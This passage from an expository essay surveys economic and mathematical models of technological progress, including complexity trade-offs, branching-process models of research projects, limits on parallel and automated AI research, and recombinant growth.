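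Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, came closer. They had performance records for 27 technologies, which improved at rates between 3 and 65 percent a year, but only one usable dependency chart, so they turned to patents. They read 60 patents closely, chose six keywords that tended to signal conflicts or unwanted side effects between parts, and counted those words in the patents for each technology. Technologies with fewer such words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

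I think that is only modest support, because words like these also appear where no parts interact. One patent on CT scanning, for example, used "problem" only to mean that the scans were slow.

The technologies in this sample improved exponentially in time, whereas the cluster model gives a power law in attempts. The two are consistent if the number of attempts grows exponentially. If it grows at rate n, costs fall at rate n/(γd). In the many-field model with growing effort, performance grew at rate n·s/b, so γd plays the same role as b/s. A long record of steady progress with growing budgets therefore can't show whether interdependent parts or new fields are absorbing the extra effort.

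### When is another part worth its trouble?

The economists Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2021), in *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, let the number of parts vary and use the harshest rule in the opening table. A firm builds a product with N elements. The best possible version has quality P(N), which rises with N, but the product also has M(N) *fail points*, or things that the firm has to get right. The firm's success at each is a random number between 0 and 1, and only the lowest one counts:

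quality = P(N) × minimum of M(N) random draws.

The lowest of M such draws is 1/(M + 1) on average. A firm with 9 fail points can therefore expect a tenth of the best possible quality, and a firm with 99 can expect a hundredth. Better prospects attract more firms, which bid up the return on capital, and since households save a fixed share of income, the economy grows faster. When P and M are large, adding an element raises economic growth if and only if

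(dP/dN)/P > (dM/dN)/M.

In words, the element has to raise the best possible quality by a larger percentage than it raises the number of fail points.

Their example is a watchmaker who has to get each element right and align it with every other. A watch with ten elements has 55 points of failure and one with eleven has 66, so the eleventh is worth adding only if it makes a perfect watch at least about 20 percent better. The number of points of failure grows roughly with the square of the number of elements. If the quality of a perfect watch grows more slowly than that, adding elements eventually makes the watchmaker worse off.

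If the watch is divided into modules, the elements within a module still have to fit each other, and so do the modules, but an element no longer has to fit every element in the other modules. The table applies the model's formulas to a watch with 1,000 elements.

| Design | Fail points | Growth for large N | 
|---|---|---|
| Every element aligned with every other | 500,500 | N² |
| 100 modules of ten, aligned with each other | 10,450 | N^(4/3) |
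| Every element self-contained | 1,000 | N |

If the best possible quality grows as N^1.5, added complexity slows growth in the first design and speeds it up in the other two. Benzell and Brynjolfsson conclude that ways of managing complexity, especially modules, matter as much for long-run growth as innovation does.

The watchmaker comes from a 1962 essay by the social scientist Herbert Simon. *The Innovation/Complexity Trade-off*, a set of slides by Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2020), quotes the essay at more length. Simon describes two watchmakers who both build watches of about 1,000 parts. The first watchmaker's watch falls apart whenever he has to put it down unfinished. The second builds his from stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts each. If an interruption comes on average once in every hundred parts, the first watchmaker has about a one in 23,000 chance of finishing a watch without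 starting again, while the second finishes nine sub-assemblies out of ten.

Modular design would also matter in the many-field model, where performance has a ceiling if the spawning rate, b, rises with the number of fields. Modules that keep most fields from interfering with each other could hold b constant, which would be enough to restore unlimited growth if new fields start at the current average.

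Physics limits how far designers can isolate a technology's components from one another, and the limit is stricter for some technologies than for others. Basnet and Magee draw on an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. A chip processes information at very low power, so its designers can isolate its components almost completely. A power-handling machine needs components that are matched to each other to be efficient, its side effects grow with the power it handles, and limits on weight and space force single parts to do several jobs.

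A more drastic option is to start again with a simpler design. Benzell and Brynjolfsson compare a modern propeller engine, which has 196 labelled parts in its patent drawings and produces 600 horsepower, with Frank Whittle's 1940 jet engine, which has about 50 and produced 2,187. Labels in a patent drawing are a rough measure of complexity, but the example shows that the number of parts doesn't have to rise with performance. In the many-field model, a redesign like this would make N smaller, so each later advance would count for more.

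Benzell and Brynjolfsson's model describes how adding parts hurts the whole better than it describes how a technology progresses over time, because a firm makes its draws once and no later research can improve a bad part. Evenly distributed draws also seem too pessimistic to me, since real watchmakers with 55 things to get right do far better than one fifty-sixth of perfection. As evidence for the model, Benzell and Brynjolfsson report that firm sizes, measured by payroll, became more unequal in three of four American sectors. The model predicts this, but so do many other explanations of why large firms have grown.

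### Refining one part or redrawing them all

Yin and Wang (2026) start from much richer data in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*. They collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconducting materials, protein structures, 385 AI tasks, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. For each task, they put the attempts in order and marked every one that beat the best result so far.

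Three patterns appeared in all nine areas. Most attempts fall within a few long periods without a new record. The number of records grows more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than the logarithm of that number. And the longer a task has gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tends to be. Early luck therefore has lasting effects, and the record totals for similar tasks come to differ widely.

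Simpler models miss at least one of these patterns. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, 10,000 attempts would give about ten records. If every attempt had the same fixed chance of success, the number of records would double whenever the attempts doubled, and past waits would not help predict future ones.

In Yin and Wang's model, a solution's quality is a weighted sum of the scores of infinitely many components. With some fixed probability, an innovator draws new scores for all components. Otherwise the innovator takes the best solution so far and redraws one component until it improves, then moves on to the next. When the current best is high, neither a redrawn component nor a completely new solution is likely to beat it, so waits are long. But after a success, the search moves to a new component, where improvement is easy again, so records come in bursts.

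The number of records after n attempts then grows as n/ln n. Increasing the attempts from 10,000 to 20,000 multiplies the number of records by about 1.9. This growth rate and the other two patterns hold for any mixture of the two methods, as long as some attempts are refinements.

The model also predicts that people will set more records when they can see and refine the current best solution. One series of programming contests changed its rules so that entries stayed hidden for the first two days. Phases with open entries produced about 2.3 times as many records as phases with hidden entries over the same interval. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the three patterns, since Yin and Wang built the model to reproduce those.

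Counting records avoids having to choose a scale, because a record is still a record after taking logarithms. But the count leaves out the size of each improvement, so it can't show whether performance is accelerating. It also tracks progress over attempts rather than years. Because the score is a weighted sum, a strong component can make up for a weak one, as with the arithmetic mean.

Neither this model nor the cluster model ever adds a part. Yin and Wang's model has an infinite supply of components from the start, and a fresh one offers easy gains without lowering the score. Their data have the same limitation, since they measure superconductors by critical temperature in every decade, even if making a useful cable from one has come to require several new specialities. McNerney and his co-authors suggested extending their model to let the design change. If advances kept adding new components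 at a fixed starting cost, attempts would spread over more and more of them, and the average component would eventually stop getting cheaper, just as the average field stops improving at the ceiling. Benzell and Brynjolfsson allow more parts, but firms take the number as given, and advances don't create new ones.

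## Can research finish when solving problems creates new ones?

Many research projects have a fixed goal, such as a working vaccine or a chip that reaches a given speed. Such a project ends when every required problem is solved. If solving a problem creates m new required problems on average, whether the project ever ends depends mostly on m. This number resembles the spawning rate b, except that a solved problem needs no more work, whereas a field always needs improving.

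Mathematicians call this a *branching process*. They first used it to work out when family names die out. The biologist Ronald Fisher later studied the spread of a mutant gene, which *Re-inventing Willis* describes as the same problem with genes in place of names. *Stochastic model of business process decomposition* (2019) applies branching processes to organised work, with each business function breaking down into a random number of smaller ones.

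If m is below 1, one starting problem creates m others on average, those create m², and so on. The expected total is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

The total is 2 problems for m = 0.5, 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. When m is close to 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in a plan. A team that believes m is 0.9 when it is 0.95 will face twice the work it planned for.

The total number of problems can also differ greatly from its average by chance. Suppose the number of new problems each solution creates follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent chance events. With m = 0.9, about 41 percent of problems then create no new ones, while about one in sixty leads to a total of more than 100. These differences mostly average out in a large project. Starting from 1,000 open problems, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about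 950. With m = 0.99, it averages 100,000 with a standard deviation of about 31,000.

When each solved problem creates one new problem on average (m = 1), the work is certain to end, but its expected size is infinite. A single problem has about a 1 in 125 chance of leading to more than 10,000 others, and about a 1 in 1,250 chance of leading to more than a million. These chances shrink too slowly for the average to be finite. The typical total is a more useful measure, and *Super-linear scaling of offsprings at criticality in branching processes* (2013) shows that it grows with the square of the number of starting problems. A project that starts with 1,000 problems will typically need to solve about a million, and one that starts with 2,000 will need to solve four times as many.

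If each solved problem creates more than one new problem on average, the project may never end. Let q be the chance that the work from a single problem eventually runs out. That happens only if the work from every new problem it creates runs out too, so if the number of new problems follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, q = e^(m(q − 1)). With m = 1.5, a project with one open problem has a chance of about 0.417 of finishing. A project with ten finishes only if the work from all ten runs out, which has a chance of q^10, or about 1 in 6,300.

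The calculation assumes that problems are independent and stay solved. In engineering, finishing one part often reopens another. Braha and Bar-Yam (2007), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Complex Product Development*, modelled a project as a network of tasks that pass information to each other, and found a similar threshold. The finished state is unstable if

β > r·⟨k_out⟩/⟨k_in·k_out⟩.

Here β is how strongly an unresolved task unsettles the tasks that depend on it, and r is the rate at which tasks get resolved. For each task, k_in counts the tasks that send it information, and k_out counts the tasks it sends information to. The angle brackets are averages over all tasks. If every task has six links in and six out, the threshold is r/6. If half the tasks have eleven of each and the other half have one of each, the average is still six, but the threshold falls to about r/10. Concentrating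 links in some tasks therefore makes it easier for a project to turn into what Dan Braha called "an endless series of revisions". When the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) announced the study, it listed remedies including modular tasks and the reuse of old solutions, both of which would lower m in the branching model.

Delays can be severe even in projects that do finish. *Performance Variability and Project Dynamics* (Huberman and Wilkinson, 2004) models large engineering and software projects whose tasks run at the same time and affect each other. In the model, average completion time rises with project size, and once random fluctuations pass a threshold, individual projects can take far longer than the average.

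### Total work and the number of rounds

The total number of problems doesn't determine how long a project takes, because many people can work at once. But nobody can start on a problem before the solution that creates it exists. Call the problems that are open at the start round one, the problems they create round two, and so on. From 1,000 open problems with m = 0.9, the expected number left after n rounds is 1,000 × 0.9^n, which falls below one after 66 rounds. With m = 0.5, it takes 10 rounds. (The last problem usually closes somewhat earlier. With Poisson numbers and m = 0.9, half of all such projects are finished by round 53.)

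Suppose each problem takes one researcher one week, and two researchers can't share a problem. The table shows how many weeks it takes for the expected number of open problems to fall from 1,000 to below one.

| Researchers | m = 0.5 | m = 0.9 | m = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,010 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 25 | 134 | 1,360 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 66 | 690 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 66 | 690 |

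Going from one researcher to ten makes the project almost ten times faster, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 makes it no faster. Computer scientists describe this limit in terms of *work*, the total amount of computation, and *span* or *depth*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. *Parallelism*, a glossary entry from the parallel programming project OpenCilk, defines parallelism as work divided by span, which is the largest speed-up possible even with infinitely many processors.

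For the project with m = 0.9, this ratio is about 150. It is 200 for m = 0.5 and about 145 for m = 0.99, so m greatly affects how long the project takes but has little effect on how much a larger team can help. The number of problems open at the start affects the ratio far more. With a million of them and m = 0.9, the team has to solve ten million problems in all, but 132 rounds are enough. That is a thousand times as much work in only twice as many rounds, so the largest possible speed-up rises to about 76,000.

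Extra researchers help least near the end. In the 66-round project, the first seven rounds account for half the work. Fewer than ten problems are open after round 44, so the last third of the time is spent on about 1 percent of the work.

Economists usually use an exponent instead to describe the penalty for working in parallel. In a common equation, the speed of progress is proportional to S^λ, where S is the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4, so doubling the number of researchers raises the speed by 68 percent. The speed has no upper limit in this equation, and a million times as many researchers would multiply it by about 32,000.

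In the table's middle column, the exponent falls from 0.99 for the step from 1 researcher to 10, to 0.88, then 0.31, and finally zero for the step from 1,000 to 10,000. An exponent estimated from teams of today's size could therefore be much too high for a far larger workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a similar refinement, in which a growing population of AI researchers takes on the most parallelizable tasks first, so each addition helps less than the one before.

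### A ceiling that research can raise

The economist Phil Trammell built such a ceiling into the growth model behind Epoch AI's 2026 objection to unlimited parallel research. Trammell starts from the fact that ideas can be reused. Two teams that do the same research produce only one discovery, whereas two factories that do the same work produce twice as many goods. More researchers therefore help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

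Trammell's example is a team of engineers trying to raise productivity at a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools *parallelization technology*, and he includes Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

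In his model, effective research input is the available research input or the most that current parallelization technology can use, whichever is smaller. He thinks the available input has usually been smaller than this ceiling. Automated research could reverse this, since the number of AI researchers might grow very quickly. What happens then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. The last column of the table, whose figures are not Trammell's, illustrates his three cases with the many-field model at φ = 1 and b/s = 0.5, where the ceiling on research speed is a power of A and applies from the start.

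| Constraint | How fast the ceiling rises | Result | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not binding | At least as fast as research input | The same explosion as in standard models | Singularity in year 20 |
| Soft | Faster than the technological frontier, but slower than research input | A slower explosion | Ceiling rises as A^0.75: singularity in year 40 |
| Hard | Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Possibly a higher growth rate, but no lasting acceleration | Ceiling rises as A^0.5: growth stays at 10 percent a year |

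This changes what past data can show about AI systems that improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. In the standard model, once AI does all the research, the feedback loop explodes if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research input behind it, and not otherwise. In Trammell's model, this faster growth is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Forecasters also need to know how quickly research raises the ceiling, which he says hardly anyone has studied. He still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, and he mainly objects to forecasts of its timing.

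Trammell shows that no feasible number of chips could remove the problem by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. A model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed to hold them all.

Realistic AI research has two other limits. First, some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run requires advances such as faster chips. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many tasks also depend on steps that must be done in order, including simulating some physical systems and making decisions that build on earlier ones. Second, researchers must learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI has an advantage here because new copies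 can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large but finite one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

Copies can also be too similar. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the sameness of today's AI copies a severe limitation, but thinks developers should eventually overcome it. He also lists ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers. The most important for the branching model is better judgement about which experiments to run, since a team that avoids dead ends needs fewer rounds.

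### Deep and narrow, or wide with ways round?

Researchers can still become faster when there is a limit on how many of them can be useful. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, separates number from speed in a thought experiment. It compares an AI company that has 4,000 researchers and one year with another that has 200,000 researchers and fifty years, but the same total computing power. The second company represents AI researchers who think fifty times faster than people. The comparison assumes a parallel exponent of about 0.3 for the larger workforce, so having fifty times as many researchers helps about as much as making the original ones three times faster, while the fiftyfold gain in speed counts in full.

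Speed is also valuable in the branching model. Fifty times more researchers can't shorten the 66-week project if it already has 1,000, but researchers who work fifty times faster could finish it in about nine days if everything speeds up. If a fifth of each week goes on an experiment that runs no faster than before, the project still takes about 14 weeks.

A commenter on the post thought much of the disagreement was about the shape of the tree of research problems. Some people imagine a deep, narrow tree, in which researchers must solve each problem before starting the next, so having faster workers or more of them makes little difference. Others imagine a wide tree with ways around any bottleneck, at least for a company that can pay for the computing power. The commenter suggested building toy models to see how much the shape matters.

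In the branching model, research finishes much sooner if problems can be solved in more than one way. Suppose every problem can be attacked in two independent ways, each of which creates 0.9 new problems on average, and only one has to succeed. A company that pursues both ways at every step will almost certainly finish within 4 rounds, compared with a typical 53 when there is only one way, though it may need up to about 24,000 attempts instead of 10,000. If only half the problems have a second way, a typical project takes about 10 rounds.

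The argument is weakest in assuming that the approaches are independent. If both need the same scarce data or the same month-long training run, both will get stuck at the same time and the second adds little. Another reader worried that a thousand AI research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over, which would make a tree that looks wide behave like a narrow one. Whether the tree is deep or wide therefore depends partly on how different the available approaches are, and neither side offered evidence on that.

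One participant in the same discussion doubted that tree models would add much to more direct evidence, such as how parallel AI research already is and what economists have found in other kinds of work. They made an exception for models of how well AI systems might coordinate. The objection is reasonable, because the results above depend on values of m and numbers of alternatives that nobody has measured in AI research. But in the branching model, direct measurements at a company with 10 researchers would show almost no penalty for growth and would not reveal the ceiling the company would hit at 1,000.

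Experiments at larger scales could close part of that gap. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would be the ceiling, and researchers could see how far better coordination tools move it. Keeping the period fixed helps separate the penalty for parallel work from the growing difficulty of the task. In his longer paper, Trammell also suggests checking which past improvements to such a training recipe work alone. Researchers could have found those at the same time, whereas improvements that help only in combination with earlier ones probably had to come in sequence.

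## Can new fields make research faster?

In the many-field model and the branching model, anything new is extra work. But other fields can also use what a new field produces. Lasers became part of atomic clocks, for example, and atomic clocks became part of GPS. The economist Songyuan Teng points out that programmers build new applications from reusable libraries, and drug researchers recombine known chemical structures.

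If progress comes from combining ideas, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, because each new idea can be paired with every earlier one. If a combination can contain any number of ideas, each new idea doubles the number of combinations.

### The cost of testing ideas

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this arithmetic. He compared research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates plant varieties to get better ones. His other example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament for his light bulb before one worked. A successful combination joins the stock of ideas and can be combined again, as the light bulb was in desk lamps and headlights.

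The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with 100 starting ideas and assumes that 1 percent of all pairs are viable. Researchers test every pair, add the viable ones to the stock of ideas, then test the new pairs this makes possible. The table continues the example, rounding down and using the essay's assumed cost of $1 million per test.

| Round | Ideas in stock | Untested pairs | Viable new ideas | Cost of testing all pairs |
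|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | $5 billion |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | $11 billion |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | $28 billion |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | $128 billion |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 | $1.6 trillion |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million | $153 trillion |

The stock grows by 40 to 50 percent a round for three rounds, which looks like ordinary exponential growth. It then grows by 89, 214 and 840 percent in the next three rounds. The sixth round would cost less than a tenth of American GDP in 2020, but the seventh would cost about seven times that year's GDP.

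From then on, money limits progress, and the number of untested pairs no longer matters. Suppose each idea earns $20 million a year and a tenth of that goes into research. With 50 ideas, that pays for 100 tests a year, one of which succeeds. The stock of ideas grows 2 percent a year, whether there are a million untested pairs or a trillion. This is why Weitzman argued that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not by their ability to think of them.

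Growth also stays steady only if the cost of finding a viable idea stays constant relative to what ideas earn. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if combining ideas gets harder and ideas are important enough to progress, but there can be a singularity if combining them gets easier. Being able to combine ideas easily therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the outcome again depends on how the difficulty of research changes. Weitzman's model also has no penalty for making a product more complicated, while Benzell and Brynjolfsson's fail points add one.

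Counting ideas also ignores their quality. The light bulb was valuable mainly because it gave better light than a candle, not because it added another source of light. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) models ideas that differ in quality. If the quality of new combinations follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one in two is better than 0 and one in six is better than 1, but only about one in 3.5 million is better than 5. Improvements therefore become rapidly harder to find, but growth in the number of combinations can offset this.

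With 100 ingredients there are 2^100 possible combinations, and the best has a quality of about 11.5. With 400 ingredients, the best has a quality of about 23. Quality doubles when the number of ingredients quadruples, so if the number of ingredients grows 4 percent a year, quality grows about 2 percent a year. Progress can therefore be exponential even when the number of combinations grows much faster than that.

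That result assumes that researchers can consider every combination for free and pay only to develop the promising ones. If they had to pay to test every combination, their budgets couldn't keep up and progress would slow. The psychohistory essay compares Jones's assumption to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's claim that useless combinations hardly ever entered an inventor's mind.

The essay also describes a 2018 model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers get worse at searching as the number of possible combinations of ideas grows. Progress in the model slows but never stops. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl doubt that AI could prevent the slowdown in the long run, because 266 ideas already have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. But this number alone doesn't show where AI would get stuck, because a searcher with a good way to ignore bad combinations,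 as Poincaré had, doesn't need time to check each one.

### A long wait, then a takeoff

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for things that are one step away from what already exists. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) gives the example of the Space Shuttle, which could not arise before rocketry. The theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) turns this into an equation, which Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, applied to the Industrial Revolution:

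M(t+1) = M(t) + P·[α₁·C(M,1) + α₂·C(M,2) + α₃·C(M,3) + …].

M is the number of kinds of goods, and C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. P and the α's set the chance that a combination gives a valuable new good, and larger combinations are less likely to succeed. For example, a better axe comes from modifying one good, and the airplane came from combining two, the glider and the internal combustion engine. Koppl and colleagues ignored combinations of more than four goods.

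With their approximate values of P = 0.0006 and αᵢ = 1/(6i)², an economy that starts with 50 goods takes about 25 steps to reach 60 and about 54 to reach 100. Around a dozen steps later, it has millions. The rules never change, but the number of four-good combinations grows roughly as the fourth power of M, so it eventually outweighs everything else.

Koppl and colleagues compared the model with world economic output from AD 1 to 2015. They concluded that a takeoff was certain to happen somewhere, and that its start in England was largely an accident. In their account, incomes stayed low for so long because population growth absorbed the early gains.

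*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) makes a much broader claim, that TAP roughly describes the growing complexity of molecules since the beginning of the universe, of living species and of human tools. In continuous time, the equation has a singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. The version with separate steps never reaches infinity, as *The TAP equation* (2022) notes, although its numbers soon become extremely large.

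The date of the explosion depends heavily on how many items the model starts with. In a continuous version that allows combinations of any size, a formula in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) implies that each extra starting item halves the time to the singularity.

Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, calls the TAP equation a curve-fitting exercise. The numbers above partly support this criticism. With those values, the takeoff comes after about 65 steps, so a run that begins in AD 1 reaches it in modern times only if each step lasts about 30 years or P is much smaller. Halving P roughly doubles the wait. The equation explains why a long flat stretch might end suddenly, but not why it ended around 1800.

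Diamond also objects that a fixed P leaves no role for inventors, entrepreneurs or laws, and so can't explain why England came first. Koppl and colleagues had a partial answer. They accepted that rulers who seize inventions lower P, and retold a Roman story about an emperor who killed the maker of unbreakable glass to protect the price of gold. But they argued that even a very low P eventually leads to a takeoff. This is true of the equation as long as P stays above zero, but the value of P can still determine whether the takeoff comes in 200 years or 20,000, which matters a great deal to people waiting for it.

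The model fits the period after the takeoff less well. Because the equation leaves out the effort of testing ideas, growth in variety should keep accelerating. Yet the psychohistory essay notes that GDP per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate for a century. Koppl and colleagues also recalled a 1960 paper that predicted a singularity in world population for Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing since about 1970.

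### Which combinations make useful parts?

A new part can hinder building as well as help it. In *The mathematical structure of innovation*, Fink and Teimouri (2019) illustrate this with three children who each scoop the same number of pieces from a box of Lego. Eve has loose bricks. Frank has glued together pieces that are often used together, such as wheels and axles, and he completes the most toys. Grace has also glued together less common combinations, such as baseplates and doors, and she completes the fewest toys because she often lacks the individual bricks she needs.

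Fink and Teimouri use the term *technological recursion* for turning a combination into a new component. They tested it on 38,970 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,363 drug combination therapies made from 901 drugs. For each list, they calculated how many items someone could make, on average, from a random selection of components. They then replaced one combination with a single new component and repeated the calculation.

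The smallest example uses the letters a, b, c and d, which can make ten words if order and repetition don't matter. Adding "ad" as a component raises the average number of words that can be made from one draw from 0.25 to 0.8. With two draws, the average rises from 1.3 to 2.1, but with three it falls from 4.25 to 4, so the new component helps people who have few components but hinders those who already have most of them.

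The table shows how many combinations of up to five components made it easier to produce the items on each list.

| List | Combinations tested | Combinations that helped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 128,413 | 4,426 | 3.4% |
| Recipes | 65,157,341 | 9,839 | 0.015% |
| Drug therapies | 3,130 | 1,381 | 44% |

Fink and Teimouri concluded that only a small fraction of combinations help. This is clearly true of words and recipes, but not of drugs, where 44 percent of combinations help. More interestingly, they found that between 97 and 99 percent of the helpful combinations were complete items, such as whole words or therapies, rather than fragments. For drugs, that makes about 1,360 complete therapies, nearly as many as the whole list contains.

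This result comes partly from the method. When a complete therapy becomes a component, a single draw is enough to make it, so complete items have a built-in advantage over fragments. Still, the gains can be large. When Fink and Teimouri repeatedly turned the most helpful pair into a component, the number of items that people could make grew by a factor of 2 to 28 over 20 rounds.

The lists never grow, so the study shows which building blocks would make known items easier to find, not whether research speeds up. But it weakens the idea that every new field is equally useful in new combinations. In the Weitzman example, 1 percent of pairs are viable however large the stock gets. If most additions are like Grace's baseplate-and-door pieces, that percentage will fall.

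### What happens when old ideas drop out?

Goods and ideas also go out of use. *The TAP equation* includes a fixed extinction rate, but extinction can only delay an explosion or prevent it from starting. Suppose that at each step, each pair of goods has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a new good, and 1 percent of existing goods disappear. A stock of fewer than about 200 goods then shrinks, while a larger one explodes, because the number of pairs grows faster than the losses.

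*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) instead assumes that each new invention makes older ones less useful. If each invention reduces the usefulness of all earlier ones by 1 percent, the usable stock never exceeds the equivalent of about 100 inventions, no matter how many exist. The number of useful pairs therefore levels off at about 5,000, so the number of inventions grows hyperbolically at first and linearly later.

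Obsolescence has the opposite effect in the many-field model, because closing a field leaves more researchers for the others. Which effect matters more depends on whether people were still getting ideas from the old field or only maintaining it.

In *Innovation-exnovation dynamics on trees and trusses*, Lee and Ortega-Díaz (2025) study a population that must innovate fast enough to stay ahead of *exnovation*, the loss of old possibilities. Possible innovations are points in a network. Firms or species move to new points at one end, while old points disappear at the other.

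A connectivity parameter, γ, determines the shape of the network. At γ = 0 it is a tree, with only one path to each point, like the sequence of mutations that leads to a species. At γ = 1 it is closer to a truss, with many paths to the same point. Technology is more like a truss. For example, electric cars could have come before combustion engines.

Complexity Science Hub's *A ‘Speed Limit’ for Innovation* (2025), a news article from the institute where both authors work, describes a system that can grow without limit, collapse, remain in balance, or enter a "Byzantine" phase in which diversity is high but change is slow. More connections speed up discovery but shrink the range of conditions under which the system is stable. Lee calls this an evolutionary speed limit and compares it to building a house of cards too quickly.

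In his explanation, the growing set of possible directions becomes hard to sustain. This resembles the many-field model, where more fields have to share the same research effort, but there research only slows, while here the population can die out. Innovation therefore lasts only if people abandon old possibilities at about the right rate. If too few disappear, the population may spread too thin, but if they disappear too quickly, obsolescence catches up with it. *Idea engines*, a conference abstract on a related model, calls a collapse caused by obsolescence a "Schumpeterian dystopia".

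The Complexity Science Hub draws lessons for innovation policy from these results, but doesn't estimate γ for any real industry. Without an estimate, nobody can tell how close a technology is to the limit, or whether dropping a particular field would help.

### Would full automation make research less original?

Researchers can combine similar ideas or very different ones. Astronomers used image-sharpening algorithms to correct the Hubble telescope's blurred pictures, for example, and doctors later adopted the same algorithms. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model how AI affects this choice. Two ideas at distance d combine successfully with probability e^(−βd/λ), and a success pays d^η, where η is between 0 and 1. The letter λ stands for the power of AI in research. Ignoring competition, the most profitable distance is

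d* = ηλ/β.

A greater λ therefore leads firms to combine more distant ideas. If AI does a share a of all research tasks and its productivity is fixed, λ is proportional to

a^κ·(1 − a)^(1−κ),

where κ is the share at which AI is most useful. With κ = 0.7, the expression is 0.50 when AI does half the tasks, 0.54 at 70 percent, 0.47 at 90 percent and 0.25 at 99 percent. At 100 percent it is zero, and so is the best distance. Bazzichi and colleagues conclude that fully automated research would undermine the creation of knowledge.

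This conclusion comes from the factor (1 − a)^(1−κ), which is meant to represent two problems. AI may favour well-explored fields with plenty of data, and firms with similar AI tools may all pursue the same ideas. Both concerns are reasonable, and the second matches Trammell's worry about AI copies that are too similar. But the model doesn't derive the collapse from how AI systems search for ideas. The formula also gives zero when AI does none of the tasks, although people combined distant ideas long before AI existed.

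Bazzichi and colleagues cite drug research in which AI helped most with moderately novel drugs, and in firms with enough expertise to reject false leads. This is a reason to expect human judgement to be valuable when AI does part of the work, but it can't show what would happen if AI could supply the judgement too.

Their argument about competition doesn't depend on that factor. Better AI makes distant combinations easier for one firm, but it also helps rivals replace that firm's product sooner, so firms have less reason to risk an ambitious project. In their simulations, falling AI prices attract more firms, and firms choose closer combinations. Knowledge then grows more slowly than when AI prices rise in step with knowledge.

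### Must the new field be mastered?

The Wright brothers' work shows how a field can be useful without being required. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) describes how the brothers solved the problem of controlling an aircraft in flight. They took from cycling the idea that the pilot must actively keep the machine balanced, from birds the idea of controlling it with the wing tips, and from windmill vanes the idea of twisting the wings. They could use these ideas without building a better bicycle or windmill. Flight control itself was required, because better engines could not make up for an aircraft that nobody could steer.

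Basnet and Magee model both effects together. In their model, people combine existing ideas into new ones, and the shared stock of ideas grows exponentially. How quickly a technology benefits depends partly on how strongly its components interact. Designers can choose which ideas to use from the stock, but they have to make any idea they build into a product work with the rest of it.

A field is required if, once all work on it stops, progress elsewhere soon stops improving the overall technology. If the technology can keep improving without that work, the field may still be a useful source of ideas, but developers can ignore it, as they can the new kinds of task in Kokotajlo's LessWrong simulation.

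A field can be both a requirement and a source of ideas, and a small change to the many-field model covers this. Suppose the number of advances a year is proportional to N^χ as well as to A^φ. The new exponent χ measures how strongly a larger number of fields speeds up research. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(φ − (1 − χ)b/s).

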